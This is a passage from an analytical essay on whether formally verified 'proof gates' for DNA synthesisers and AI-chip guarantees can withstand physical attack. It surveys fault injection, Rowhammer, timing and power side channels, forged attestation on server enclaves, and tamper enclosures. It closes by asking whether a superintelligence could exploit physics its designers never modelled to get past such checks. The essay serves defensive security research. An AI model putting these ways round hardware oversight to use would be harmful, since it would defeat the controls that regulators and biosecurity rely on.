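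The researchers then caused real errors by heating the memory chips with a spotlight bulb two centimetres away, after considering a neutron source of the kind used in oil exploration. Isolated bits began to flip between 80 and 100 °C. An attack took about a minute of heating, and in about 15 trials against IBM's version the success rate was roughly the 71% they had predicted. They had opened the computer's case, and thought that in a closed desktop computer other parts might fail before the memory did.

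The soundness proofs were correct, but they assumed that "the computer faithfully executes its specified instruction set". The heated memory violated this assumption by returning a different word from the one the program had stored.

### Why a proof checker is in the same position

The theorem for Candle, the verified checker, has the same premise. Govindavajhala and Appel expected their technique to work against proof-carrying code too, and Appel was well placed to judge because he had worked on proof-carrying code.

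Most importantly, the attacker chose the program. An accidental error usually hits a bit that doesn't matter. An earlier study estimated that a random error in the code of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, would compromise it about 0.1% of the time, though the 70% figure is for errors in data, not code.

A proof gate always gets its input from the customer it is checking. Most invalid proofs fail in many places, but a customer can write one that fails at a single comparison, so one error there is enough for the checker to accept the proof. If the checker's timing is predictable, the customer can work out when that comparison will happen. Someone who holds the device can then try to disturb it at that moment through its power supply or clock, or with a laser.

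A Java program can wait for an error and react to it. A proof that the checker reads as data can't do either, so in that respect it is a weaker tool for an attacker, and the 70% rate doesn't carry over to the synthesiser. The rate there would depend on how precisely the attacker can place a fault. Using Candle in the normal way would run the customer's code beside the checker, where it could wait for an error and react to it, which is another reason not to use Candle that way.

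*CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) studied CHERI, the family of designs that includes Morello and CHERIoT-Ibex. Schreyer used an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, to flip bits in the data that limits each memory access, or to skip the check of that data. One or two precisely placed faults were enough for each of four standard kinds of attack. This doesn't contradict any proof about CHERI, because its designers exclude physical attacks from what they promise. The attacks would also be harder on real equipment, which doesn't place every fault exactly where the experimenter wants it, as an emulator does.

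### Faults from software alone

An attacker may not need to touch the device. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly opening one row of cells makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, until some lose their bits before the next refresh. This attack is called Rowhammer, and Omohundro hopes to rule it out by proof.

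Kim and his colleagues found such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. The most sensitive cells failed after 139,000 openings, which take 7 milliseconds at about 50 nanoseconds each, well within the refresh period. Their test program needed no special privileges and only read data.

Manufacturers added defences, but they also packed cells closer together, and denser memory flips more easily. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites thresholds of 10,000 openings for a later generation and 4,800 for a type of low-power memory. The current DDR5 standard resisted better until Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues worked out how its defences operate (*Phoenix*, 2026). They flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested and gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. SecurityWeek reports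 that SK Hynix made all 15 modules.

According to Notebookcheck, a third of the modules were vulnerable to an attack that alters sudo, the program that decides whether a user may act as administrator. An attacker would want to do something similar to a proof gate, which is also a trusted program that accepts or refuses requests.

Graphics processors, which run most AI models, looked safer at first. Lin and two co-authors attacked four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off, and got only eight bit flips. Even so, a single flip could cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model by 56 to 80 percentage points. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 7,000 times as many flips per section on the A6000, and between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte across four processor models. The team found none on the newer processors and other memory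 types they tried.

Later attacks caused more flips because the attackers had learned how the A6000 merges memory requests and when its built-in defence acts, not because the hardware had become worse. The first count of eight flips therefore reflected what the attackers knew in 2025 more than what the memory could withstand. A regulator who had treated that count as a measured failure rate would have been badly wrong.

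All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the machine, which a synthesiser that runs only its checker doesn't allow. However, the proof determines which earlier lines the checker rereads, so a customer could try to write a proof that makes the checker itself hammer the memory. None of these teams tried this, but it is conceivable, since *HammerSim* (2026) notes that harmless programs have flipped bits by accident.

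A small checker can avoid Rowhammer by keeping its code and data in static memory, which holds each bit in a circuit that needs no refreshing. But in 2003 Govindavajhala and Appel reported that static memory suffered far more errors from natural radiation than dynamic memory, and they considered error detection essential for it.

### Two defences for memory

Kim and his colleagues proposed a defence that makes no attempt to recognise an attack. Each time a program opens a row, the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability p. If a bit flips only after N openings without a refresh, the chance that a given series of N openings succeeds is

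(1 − p)^N.

If each opening of a memory row has probability p of triggering a refresh of its neighbour, and N openings without a refresh can flip a bit there, an attacker's chance of getting through N openings without a refresh is (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 in 1,000 and N at 139,000, this is about 10^-60. No attacker can improve on it without predicting the random choices, however intelligent they are, but the guarantee depends on N, which has to be measured on the chips. With N at 4,800, the same p gives 0.8%, which is useless against someone who can try thousands of times. Raising p to 2% lowers the chance to about 10^-42, but someone first has to notice that N has fallen. Marazzi and colleagues want memory that counts the openings of each row instead, but the counter also has to be set for the right N.

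Error-correcting memory handles bit flips from any cause. It typically stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, with the extra bits chosen so that any two valid words differ in at least four bit positions.

- After one flip, the original is the closest valid word, so the memory restores it.
- After two flips, the word is at least two steps from every valid word. The memory reports an error that it can't correct.
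- After three flips, the word may be one step from a different valid word, and the memory then "corrects" it to the wrong data.

The first two results are theorems about every pattern of one or two flips, including patterns an attacker chose. Govindavajhala and Appel recommended this kind of memory. They thought that if errors were rare and random, three flips in one word, without smaller errors first as a warning, would be vanishingly unlikely.

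In the *GPUThor* experiments they were neither. With error correction off, the team found 387 double flips and two triple flips in groups of bits that the code would have protected. With it on, they still took control of the computer that contained an A6000. Preparation took four days and the attack itself less than two minutes. One version relied on a triple flip. Another used double flips, which the processor did detect, but it went on working for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped, and the attack needed less than one. (This version works only if the computer leaves a common memory protection switched off.)

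A synthesiser should therefore block the valves before anything can use the damaged data, and it can tolerate stopping at the first uncorrectable error. It would also need protection outside the memory, because a bit can flip inside the processor or on the way to it.

### Checking twice

The simplest protection for the processor is to check every proof twice. If a disturbance causes the error the attacker needs in one check out of 1,000, and each check needs its own disturbance, the attacker succeeds once in a million tries.

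Running the check twice works against a momentary fault, such as a skipped instruction. A flipped bit in memory stays flipped until something overwrites it, so a second check that reads the same copy of the proof will repeat the mistake. The machine should load the proof from a separate copy before the second check.

*Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that in early tests of encryption software for small devices, setting one variable to zero bypassed authentication. After the developers added a redundant comparison, about 2,700 trials, each with a single simulated fault, ended in a safe rejection or an explicit error.

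A verdict of 0 or 1 is fragile in the same way, because flipping one bit reverses it. Designers can instead represent "accept" by a long bit pattern that differs from "reject" in, say, 32 places, and treat every other pattern as a rejection. But a circuit must eventually convert the pattern into a voltage that opens a valve, and an attacker can then target that circuit.

The protection that repetition gives can be formally verified. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014), in *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, found replacements for almost every instruction in a common Arm instruction set, and formally verified that skipping any one instruction in a replacement doesn't change its result. For example, a program can write "reject" to the output twice, so that if one write is skipped, the other still happens. But they warn that two faults can defeat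 protections based on redundancy, and that injecting two is practical if there is enough time between them.

### What three devices share

Several devices can also check the same proof at the same time. Suppose each wrongly accepts a bad proof with probability p = 10^-6, and the synthesiser follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-12.

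Now assume that 1% of each device's errors (an invented figure) come from something that affects all three, such as a surge on a common power line. All three devices are then wrong together with probability 0.01 × 10^-6 = 10^-8, and voting can't correct the error. The total error probability is about 10^-8, over 3,000 times the first result.

| Arrangement | All errors independent | 1% of errors shared |
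|---|---|---|
| One device | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| Majority of three | 3 × 10^-12 | 10^-8 |
| Majority of five | 10^-17 | 10^-8 |
| All three must accept | 10^-18 | 10^-8 |

Adding devices or using a stricter rule greatly improves the figures in the middle column but barely changes those in the last. A gate should still require all three devices to accept, although this doesn't remove the errors they share.

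The 1% figure would apply only to accidental faults. If a single disturbance on the common power line can fool all three devices, an attacker has no reason to disturb them one at a time, and all the errors that matter are then shared.

Designers can give each of the three devices its own power supply, clock and copy of the proof, and keep the devices some distance apart. All three must still receive the same proof, but using different checking programs helps reduce the risk this creates. The owner of the synthesiser can also heat the whole machine in an oven.

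Voting handled random faults well in radiation tests. PULP Platform, a research project on open-source chips, built a chip with three voting processor cores and error-correcting memory, then exposed it to neutron and proton beams. The chip detected and corrected every fault in its cores and memory, though the researchers found some remaining vulnerabilities. The tests did not cover faults aimed by an attacker, because the particles struck at random.

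### Designs proved to withstand k faults

Averages are no use against someone who aims, so some engineers prove that a circuit withstands every possible combination of up to k faults. Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues (2024), in *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, define this for a circuit that can raise an alert. The circuit is k-secure, with a delay of d clock ticks, if for every run, however long, and every choice of at most k faults,

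no alert up to tick n + d ⟹ correct outputs up to tick n.

An alert may come up to d ticks after a wrong output, so the valves must wait at least that long before opening. A delay of a few ticks doesn't matter for DNA synthesis.

This is hard to prove because a fault can remain in a register for any length of time before it does damage. Tollec and colleagues divide the registers into groups and prove that k faults either trigger an alert or stay within at most k groups. If this is true at one clock tick, it is true at the next, so the result covers every program and runs of any length. There must be at least k + 1 groups, because otherwise k faults could corrupt all of them and leave nothing to reveal the error.

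In a development version of the Ibex processor in OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, two cores run the same program and a comparator raises an alert if they disagree. A proof shows that this design catches any single bit flip in either core or in the comparator.

Tollec and colleagues' analysis also exposed a hole in the register file of OpenTitan's processor. The register file is the small store of numbers the processor is working on, and it relies on an error-detecting code instead of comparison. Some single bit flips there went undetected, and one could make a program that checks PINs take the wrong path. The first stage of OpenTitan's start-up was safe because its software had extra checks. Tollec and colleagues designed a fix and proved that it works, and OpenTitan adopted it. Years of testing might have missed the hole, and a proof gate would benefit from the same analysis.

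Such proofs need to cover the list of gates rather than the Verilog. *SYNFI* (2022), which describes another tool for analysing faults, warns that translating Verilog into gates can weaken protections based on redundancy. A program that removes unnecessary gates may remove the second copy of a circuit, because the copy never changes the result unless a fault occurs.

Fault resistance is harder to prove for larger values of k. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) shows that deciding whether a circuit resists faults is NP-complete. In its tests, an older tool did not finish 23 of the 48 tasks within the 24 hours allowed for each, although the paper's new method was much faster.

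The OpenTitan result is for k = 1, so it doesn't cover an attacker who flips matching bits in both cores. It also assumes that all registers follow the same clock and that a fault changes one gate at one tick. A dip in the supply voltage can disturb hundreds of gates at once, in both cores and the comparator. Some designs run the second core a few ticks behind the first, so that a brief dip affects the two at different points in the program. A longer dip can still disturb both cores as each reaches the critical step, and no theorem for a small k covers it.

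## Keeping keys secret on hardware the attacker can reach

A leak reveals what a chip computes but, unlike a fault, doesn't change it. The proof check uses no secret, so a leak from it could at most help a customer decide when to cause a fault.

The synthesiser has to keep its attestation key and any one-time authentication keys secret, even from an owner who can spend years trying to extract them from the device.

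### What one stolen key is worth

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that each processor uses a built-in secret to derive the attestation key that signs its reports. The maker signs a certificate for the key, so anyone who trusts the maker can confirm that a report came from a genuine processor.

That conclusion holds only if the key has never left the processor. If an owner extracts the key and uses it to vouch for a doctored synthesiser, the chemical supplier will find both signatures valid and ship the chemicals, even though the cryptography is working as designed.

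A stranger who hosts an Airlock could use the same trick. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, the Airlock holds the family's passport and 300 euros for the agency, and a host with a stolen key could take both.

If the chemical company accepts a report from any genuine machine, an attacker needs only one key from the whole fleet. With N machines, each of which has leaked its key with probability p, the chance that at least one key is loose is

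1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a million machines and a p of one in a million, this is 63%. The company can reduce the risk by accepting only the key of the machine it is supplying. A key stolen from another machine is then useless, but a customer who extracts the key from the supplied machine can still deceive the company.

### Secrets in the timing

Many side channels come from code that does different amounts of work for different secrets. For example, a lock might compare a four-digit PIN with the correct one from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. Each correct digit then makes the reply a microsecond slower. An attacker can try all ten first digits, keep the one with the slowest reply, and move on to the second. This takes at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

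Random delays don't help much. If they vary by about 10 microseconds, averaging 10,000 replies reduces the error to about 0.1 microseconds, which makes the difference measurable again. It is better to compare all four digits every time, so that the reply always takes equally long. Programmers call this constant-time code. A lock can also limit the number of guesses, but a chip that signs reports on request has to keep answering.

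Roche showed in *EUCLEAK* (2024) that Infineon's SLE 78, a certified security chip, had contained a subtler version of this mistake for 14 years. The chip is inside the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts. Infineon advertised that the chip had two processors that check each other and that it calculated on encrypted data, so it was much better protected than most.

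The YubiKey signs with elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number k and calculates from it a number r, which it publishes. If h is the hash of the message and d is the secret key, the other published number is

s = (h + r·d)/k,

where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed prime. Anyone who learns k can therefore work out the key:

d = (s·k − h)/r.

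With the prime 11, h = 3, r = 5, d = 7 and k = 4, the chip publishes s = 4. An attacker who knows k can find d by calculating (4 × 4 − 3)/5, which is 13/5. Dividing 13 by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, so d is 7, because 5 × 7 also leaves a remainder of 2. Real keys have about 77 digits, but the calculation is just as easy.

Dividing by k requires modular inversion, and in Infineon's software the time this took depended on the number being inverted. Roche measured that time through the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The attack needed physical access to the YubiKey and equipment worth about 11,000 euros, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, notes that whoever has the secret key can clone the device. Infineon patched its software quickly, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7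 or later are safe from this attack.

NinjaLab, which Roche co-founded, says about 80 certification evaluations had missed the flaw. They took place under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. According to a passage from Roche's paper quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security (2024), they took place between 2010 and 2024, all at level 4 or 5 for vulnerability testing, where 5 is the highest. The flaw also affected Infineon's newer chips, including one of the kind that computers use for attestation.

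If each evaluation had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. The evaluators examined the same software with similar methods, so they probably shared a blind spot, and the eightieth certificate would then have added very little to the first. In 2021 NinjaLab had also extracted a key from Google's Titan security key, which uses another maker's chip, so Infineon wasn't an isolated case.

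### What a proof against leaks assumes

Engineers can prove that code doesn't leak, but they first have to specify what the attacker can measure. This specification is called a leakage model. Let L(x, d) be everything the attacker sees when the device processes a public input x with the secret key d. The proof then has to show that

L(x, d) = L(x, d′)

for every input x and every pair of keys d and d′. If this is true, the measurements look the same whatever the key is, and no intelligence can learn anything about the key from them.

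For constant-time code, L usually includes the instructions the processor executes and the memory addresses it uses, but not the data at those addresses. The timing proofs for small devices let the attacker see the 0 or 1 on each output wire at every clock tick. If an attacker can measure something that L leaves out, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the key stays secret.

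Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted signing keys from widely used constant-time code in the cryptographic library OpenSSL while it ran inside a protected area of an AMD server. The server encrypted its memory, but it always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone watching the memory could see when a value repeated and work out the key from the repetitions. The leakage model had assumed that an attacker could not see the contents of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), an earlier attack on Intel servers used the same weakness.

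Other leaks are covered by the formal model but remain because nobody has made the code constant-time. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed people's messages to an AI model word for word from a protected Intel machine, without physical access to the server. The tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the AI model, looked up different addresses for different words, and the attacker could see which parts of the processor's cache it used.

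Power use is harder to deal with, because almost every operation affects it a little. A common defence, called masking, splits each secret bit into m random-looking parts that reveal it only in combination. If the noise in a measurement is v times as strong as the signal from one part, an attacker needs very roughly

v^m

measurements. With v at 100, this is 10,000 measurements for two parts and 100 million for four. The proof assumes that the parts leak separately and that v is at least as large as the designers think. A better probe that reduces v to 10 brings the four-part figure down to 10,000. The exponent comes from mathematics, but v depends on the chip and on the attacker's equipment.

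### Enclosures that destroy what they hold

A customer can measure more with a probe than over a network connection, so designers also try to keep probes away. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident one, such as a sealed box, shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing its keys.

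A typical tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, and a sensor notices. Other sensors measure temperature, radiation, laser light and sudden changes in voltage. Temperature matters partly because very cold memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine. The keys are safe only if

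t_detect + t_erase < t_reach,

where t_detect is the time the sensors take to notice the intrusion, t_erase is the time it takes to erase the keys, and t_reach is the time the attacker needs to reach them.

Some enclosures avoid the need for a battery by never storing the key. They measure tiny irregularities in their own mesh and calculate the key from them when they need it. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Drilling changes the measurements, so the enclosure can no longer calculate the key. But calculating the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond. While the chip is using the key, the key also has to be in ordinary circuits, where an attacker may be able to read it.

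The American standard FIPS 140 ranks cryptographic devices on four levels. Roughly, level 1 requires no special physical protection, level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and level 3 requires the device to erase its keys when someone opens the cover. At level 4, the device must detect penetration from any direction and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers reveal little about how the protections work, so outsiders have few ways to judge them. The level 4 certificates are based on testing, as Infineon's were, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that sensors detect every possible attack.

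Sensitive tamper sensors make it easier for vandals to disable a machine, but less sensitive ones make it easier for careful attackers to avoid detection. If each of 100,000 enclosures has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a false alarm, about ten devices a year will destroy themselves for no reason. Designers can limit the damage by matching the response to the threat. A synthesiser that has erased only its attestation key still refuses bad orders, and the maker can install a new key after an inspection, whereas a chip that has burnt out its own circuits cannot be repaired.

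### The attacks on server enclaves

Most attestation today comes from ordinary server processors with far weaker physical protection. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt programs and shield them from the rest of the machine in protected areas, often called enclaves. In 2025, researchers broke all three by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

KU Leuven helped develop Battering RAM, the cheapest of these attacks. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers the second, and Chuang and colleagues built the third. They write that an earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

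| Attack | Cost | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted attestation keys from fully trusted Intel machines |

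Chuang and colleagues also used a stolen key to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI software with no protection. A regulator who relied on that check to see which program an AI chip was running would have been deceived.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a fault in its product. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Yet the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, had counted simple monitoring of the memory bus as in scope. Chuang and colleagues point out that server enclaves were meant for guarded data centres, but that many customers use them to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. The makers' position is consistent, but it means their attestation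 is weak evidence about a machine in a stranger's possession. Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair the memory encryption in current processors.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact board that an attacker can install in minutes. It runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier equipment had to slow the memory down. The board drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, this was enough to forge attestation reports.

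Some forgeries no longer require anyone to touch the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets whoever controls the program managing an AMD server's virtual machines read and change their protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* presents another software attack that reads protected data on AMD processors. An AI can get access to the machine's software much more easily than it can get help from a person with a circuit board.

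Attestation can also mislead a client when every key is safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a finding by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden that a client can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one, because the protocol verifies the software but not which machine is responding. Sardar's team tested seven ways to tie the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

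Intel's Xeon 7 will be its last processor to include SGX, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). But dropping SGX is meant to suit cloud companies, and its successor is TDX, which *TEE.fail* and *DDRop* both attacked.

### Trusting the place instead of the chip

The main response has been to check where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected program is running in a particular data centre. It assumes that the operator would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat either side. Blockchain networks that used to admit any machine with a valid report have become stricter. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an engineer in that industry, found that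 every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

The engineer also points out that a government can secretly order a data centre to cooperate. Using several operators helps protect the correctness of results against this, but makes secrets less safe. Suppose each of five operators independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. If all five must accept a proof, the chance that compromised operators can get a false one accepted is about 3 in 10 million. If all five hold the same key, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 23%.

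A proof gate should therefore rely on secrets as little as possible. But no data centre operator can vouch for a benchtop synthesiser in a customer's laboratory, so a remote supplier must rely on the machine's own key alone.

### AI chips in a hostile owner's hands

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem for AI training chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They want rival states to be able to prove claims to each other, such as that neither has trained a model above an agreed size, without revealing how their models work. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine four such uses in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

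Each AI chip would sit in a secure enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. In the preferred design, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It would record what the chip does, sign statements about it and, if the parties want, block forbidden work. The tamper response would be a separate system, so that nobody could trigger it over a network.

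The design can offer three kinds of promise, which need very different hardware.

| Promise | How the design keeps it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Seals, cameras and signed records expose cheating afterwards | Inspectors examine enough of the chips |
| Prevention | The chip destroys itself before anyone can bypass the rules | The response is faster than every attack |
| Delay | Licences expire, and outside data has to wait before use | Clocks and counters stay intact |

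Tamper detection works against owners who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Petrie and Aarne compare them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig emissions tests. A company could tamper with a few chips and report them as lost, but doing this with thousands would be hard.

Prevention is needed against owners who don't mind getting caught, such as a government that decides to abandon a treaty. The overview calls for enclosures that could withstand even highly motivated states. The technical report says that such attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Prevention against a state is therefore still a research goal.

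The rules themselves can cause delay. Suppose chips stop each training run at 10^26 operations, and data from outside has to wait three months before a new run can use it. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 operations by feeding a half-trained model back in would need ten restarts, which would take at least 30 months.

The number of chips an attacker needs also favours the defender. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on 16,000 chips. If breaking each enclosure cost $10,000 (an invented figure), a training run of that size would cost an extra $160 million. But some attacks don't have to be repeated for each chip. One way to disable a stolen chip is to make it erase software it needs to run, but a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak that software to every owner. An attacker who found a flaw in the guarantee processor's program could also reuse it on other chips.

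Building the enclosure is difficult too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work, partly because AI chips produce so much heat. A modern chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving an opening for a probe. One idea for detecting intrusion is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and watch for changes in how they reflect. Repairs are also a problem, because a technician who opens an enclosure looks much like an attacker and hardware can fail often. Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware.

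The original idea came from David Dalrymple, a co-author of the overview. He imagined tamper-proof devices with no software bugs, so nobody would need to inspect them or even know where they were. The overview says nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it has been widely used, and recommends occasional inspections for early versions.

Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that protections built into chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to replace older hardware, while a tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips might take one to three years. The enclosure could therefore arrive sooner, but it detects tampering rather than prevents it. Detection may be enough for AI training, which takes weeks and thousands of chips, but a single synthesiser can make a virus before any inspector arrives.

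## What intelligence adds to a physical attack

Humans devised Rowhammer, the lamp attack on Java, the attack on the YubiKey, and the circuit boards that read server memory. Nobody knows how much further a superintelligence would get against the same chips. If it would not get much further, the best human laboratories can measure how strong a proof gate is.

Chip evaluators treat skill as one of several things an attack requires. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide for security evaluators, rates an attack by the time it takes, the expertise, equipment and access it needs, and how much the attacker must know about the device. Evaluators score finding an attack and carrying it out separately, then add the points. A superintelligence would have all the expertise it needed and could learn a lot about a device from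 papers and manuals, but it would still need access and equipment. A widely used classification of attackers puts clever outsiders in the lowest of three classes and funded organisations in the highest.

But these factors aren't independent, because a good idea can replace an expensive instrument. Govindavajhala and Appel used a lamp to flip bits in an open computer, while Rowhammer flips them with only a program. Equipment for watching a server's memory has also become over a hundred times cheaper. A regulator therefore can't assume that an attack needing a laboratory today will always need one.

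### Effects the designer left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of superintelligence, argues that people can't list everything a smarter opponent might do. His *Logical game* contrasts real chess with a purely logical version in which the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In real chess, a player can also bribe the opponent or rearrange the board when nobody is looking. As mathematics, a proof check is a logical game, and Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even the most powerful AI can't win it by proving a false theorem. But the synthesiser's chip is a physical device, so an attacker can also try things that the rules of logic don't cover, as in real chess.

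In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know the facts that make it work. A superintelligence might similarly use regularities in a chip's behaviour that its designers never modelled, and the designers might not recognise the attack even if they saw the plan.

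The best physical evidence for this comes from experiments that used no intelligence. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how a genetic algorithm configured a corner of an FPGA to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A genetic algorithm scores a set of candidates, recombines the better ones, changes them at random and repeats. An engineer would have used a clock or a timing component, but this circuit had neither. Many people thought the task was impossible for such a circuit, because its 100 logic cells each react within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone takes a millisecond to repeat.

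A computer loaded each candidate, a string of 1,800 bits, into the real chip and measured how well the output voltage separated the two tones. With 50 candidates per generation, 5,000 generations and five seconds per test, the search took

50 × 5,000 × 5 s ≈ 14.5 days,

plus some overhead. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit made no visible mistakes. Only 32 cells contributed to the result, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields, and the chip's digital description includes neither.

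*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady wave, from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some circuits scored well without oscillating, by using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Others worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, or stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The successful oscillators didn't oscillate in simulations that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

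So unmodelled effects exist in ordinary electronics, and a search can exploit them without a model of how they work. A superintelligence would presumably search much better than a genetic algorithm. But these experiments differ from an attack on a gate in several ways.

A customer can't rewire the proof checker the way Thompson's algorithm could rewire its circuit. Engineers also forbid the uncontrolled feedback loops that Thompson's circuit relied on, and they use a clock so that small analogue disturbances die out before the next tick. These differences make analogue effects harder to exploit but don't eliminate them, as Rowhammer shows.

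The search also needed a graded score. Evolution failed in Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold. A synthesiser that answers only "accept" or "reject" gives an attacker the same kind of feedback. But even a checker with no secrets can give the attacker a graded score if its response time or power use reveals how close an attempt came, as with the lock that checks a PIN digit by digit.

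Finally, the evolved circuits were fragile. Thompson's worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made mistakes when he put a light bulb next to the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when it was moved to another corner of the same chip. Another circuit from the final population of 50 scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. An attack that depends on such effects may need retuning for every chip.

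### Known laws and unknown consequences

Omohundro answers worries about unmodelled physics with Carroll's claim that the laws behind everyday matter are completely known. This claim goes further than saying that no experiment has contradicted these laws so far. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) points out that only experiments could show the limits of Newton's law of gravity, whereas a quantum field theory specifies the range of energies in which it should hold, if a few basic principles are true. He considers this a good reason for confidence but not a proof. If he is right, an attacker is very unlikely to find a new force that passes through the synthesiser's case and opens the valves.

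However, none of the publicly known attacks needed a new force. Rowhammer and the evolved radio both obey laws that physicists had long known. People had missed a consequence of those laws in a particular arrangement of matter. Carroll says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels. His argument doesn't address Yudkowsky's main worry, because a superintelligence could work out consequences of those laws that people haven't.

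A chess novice can know every rule and still have no idea what a strong program will do next. But in tic-tac-toe, people can work out every possible game, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. *Rich domain* makes the same distinction by calling a domain "rich" if people can't search all its best strategies and its known mechanics don't easily give absolute limits on what can happen.

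A designer can try to leave an attacker fewer strategies, as in tic-tac-toe, by building the gate as a small chip that runs one program, with static memory and no other software, rather than as a server. Omohundro's spring has an absolute limit, but nobody has found a limit that covers every way of disturbing a real chip.

### Measurements that thought can't replace

An attacker usually has to test ideas on a device. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. If an attack needs t_think of thinking and t_wait of waiting, an attacker who thinks s times as fast needs

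t_think/s + t_wait.

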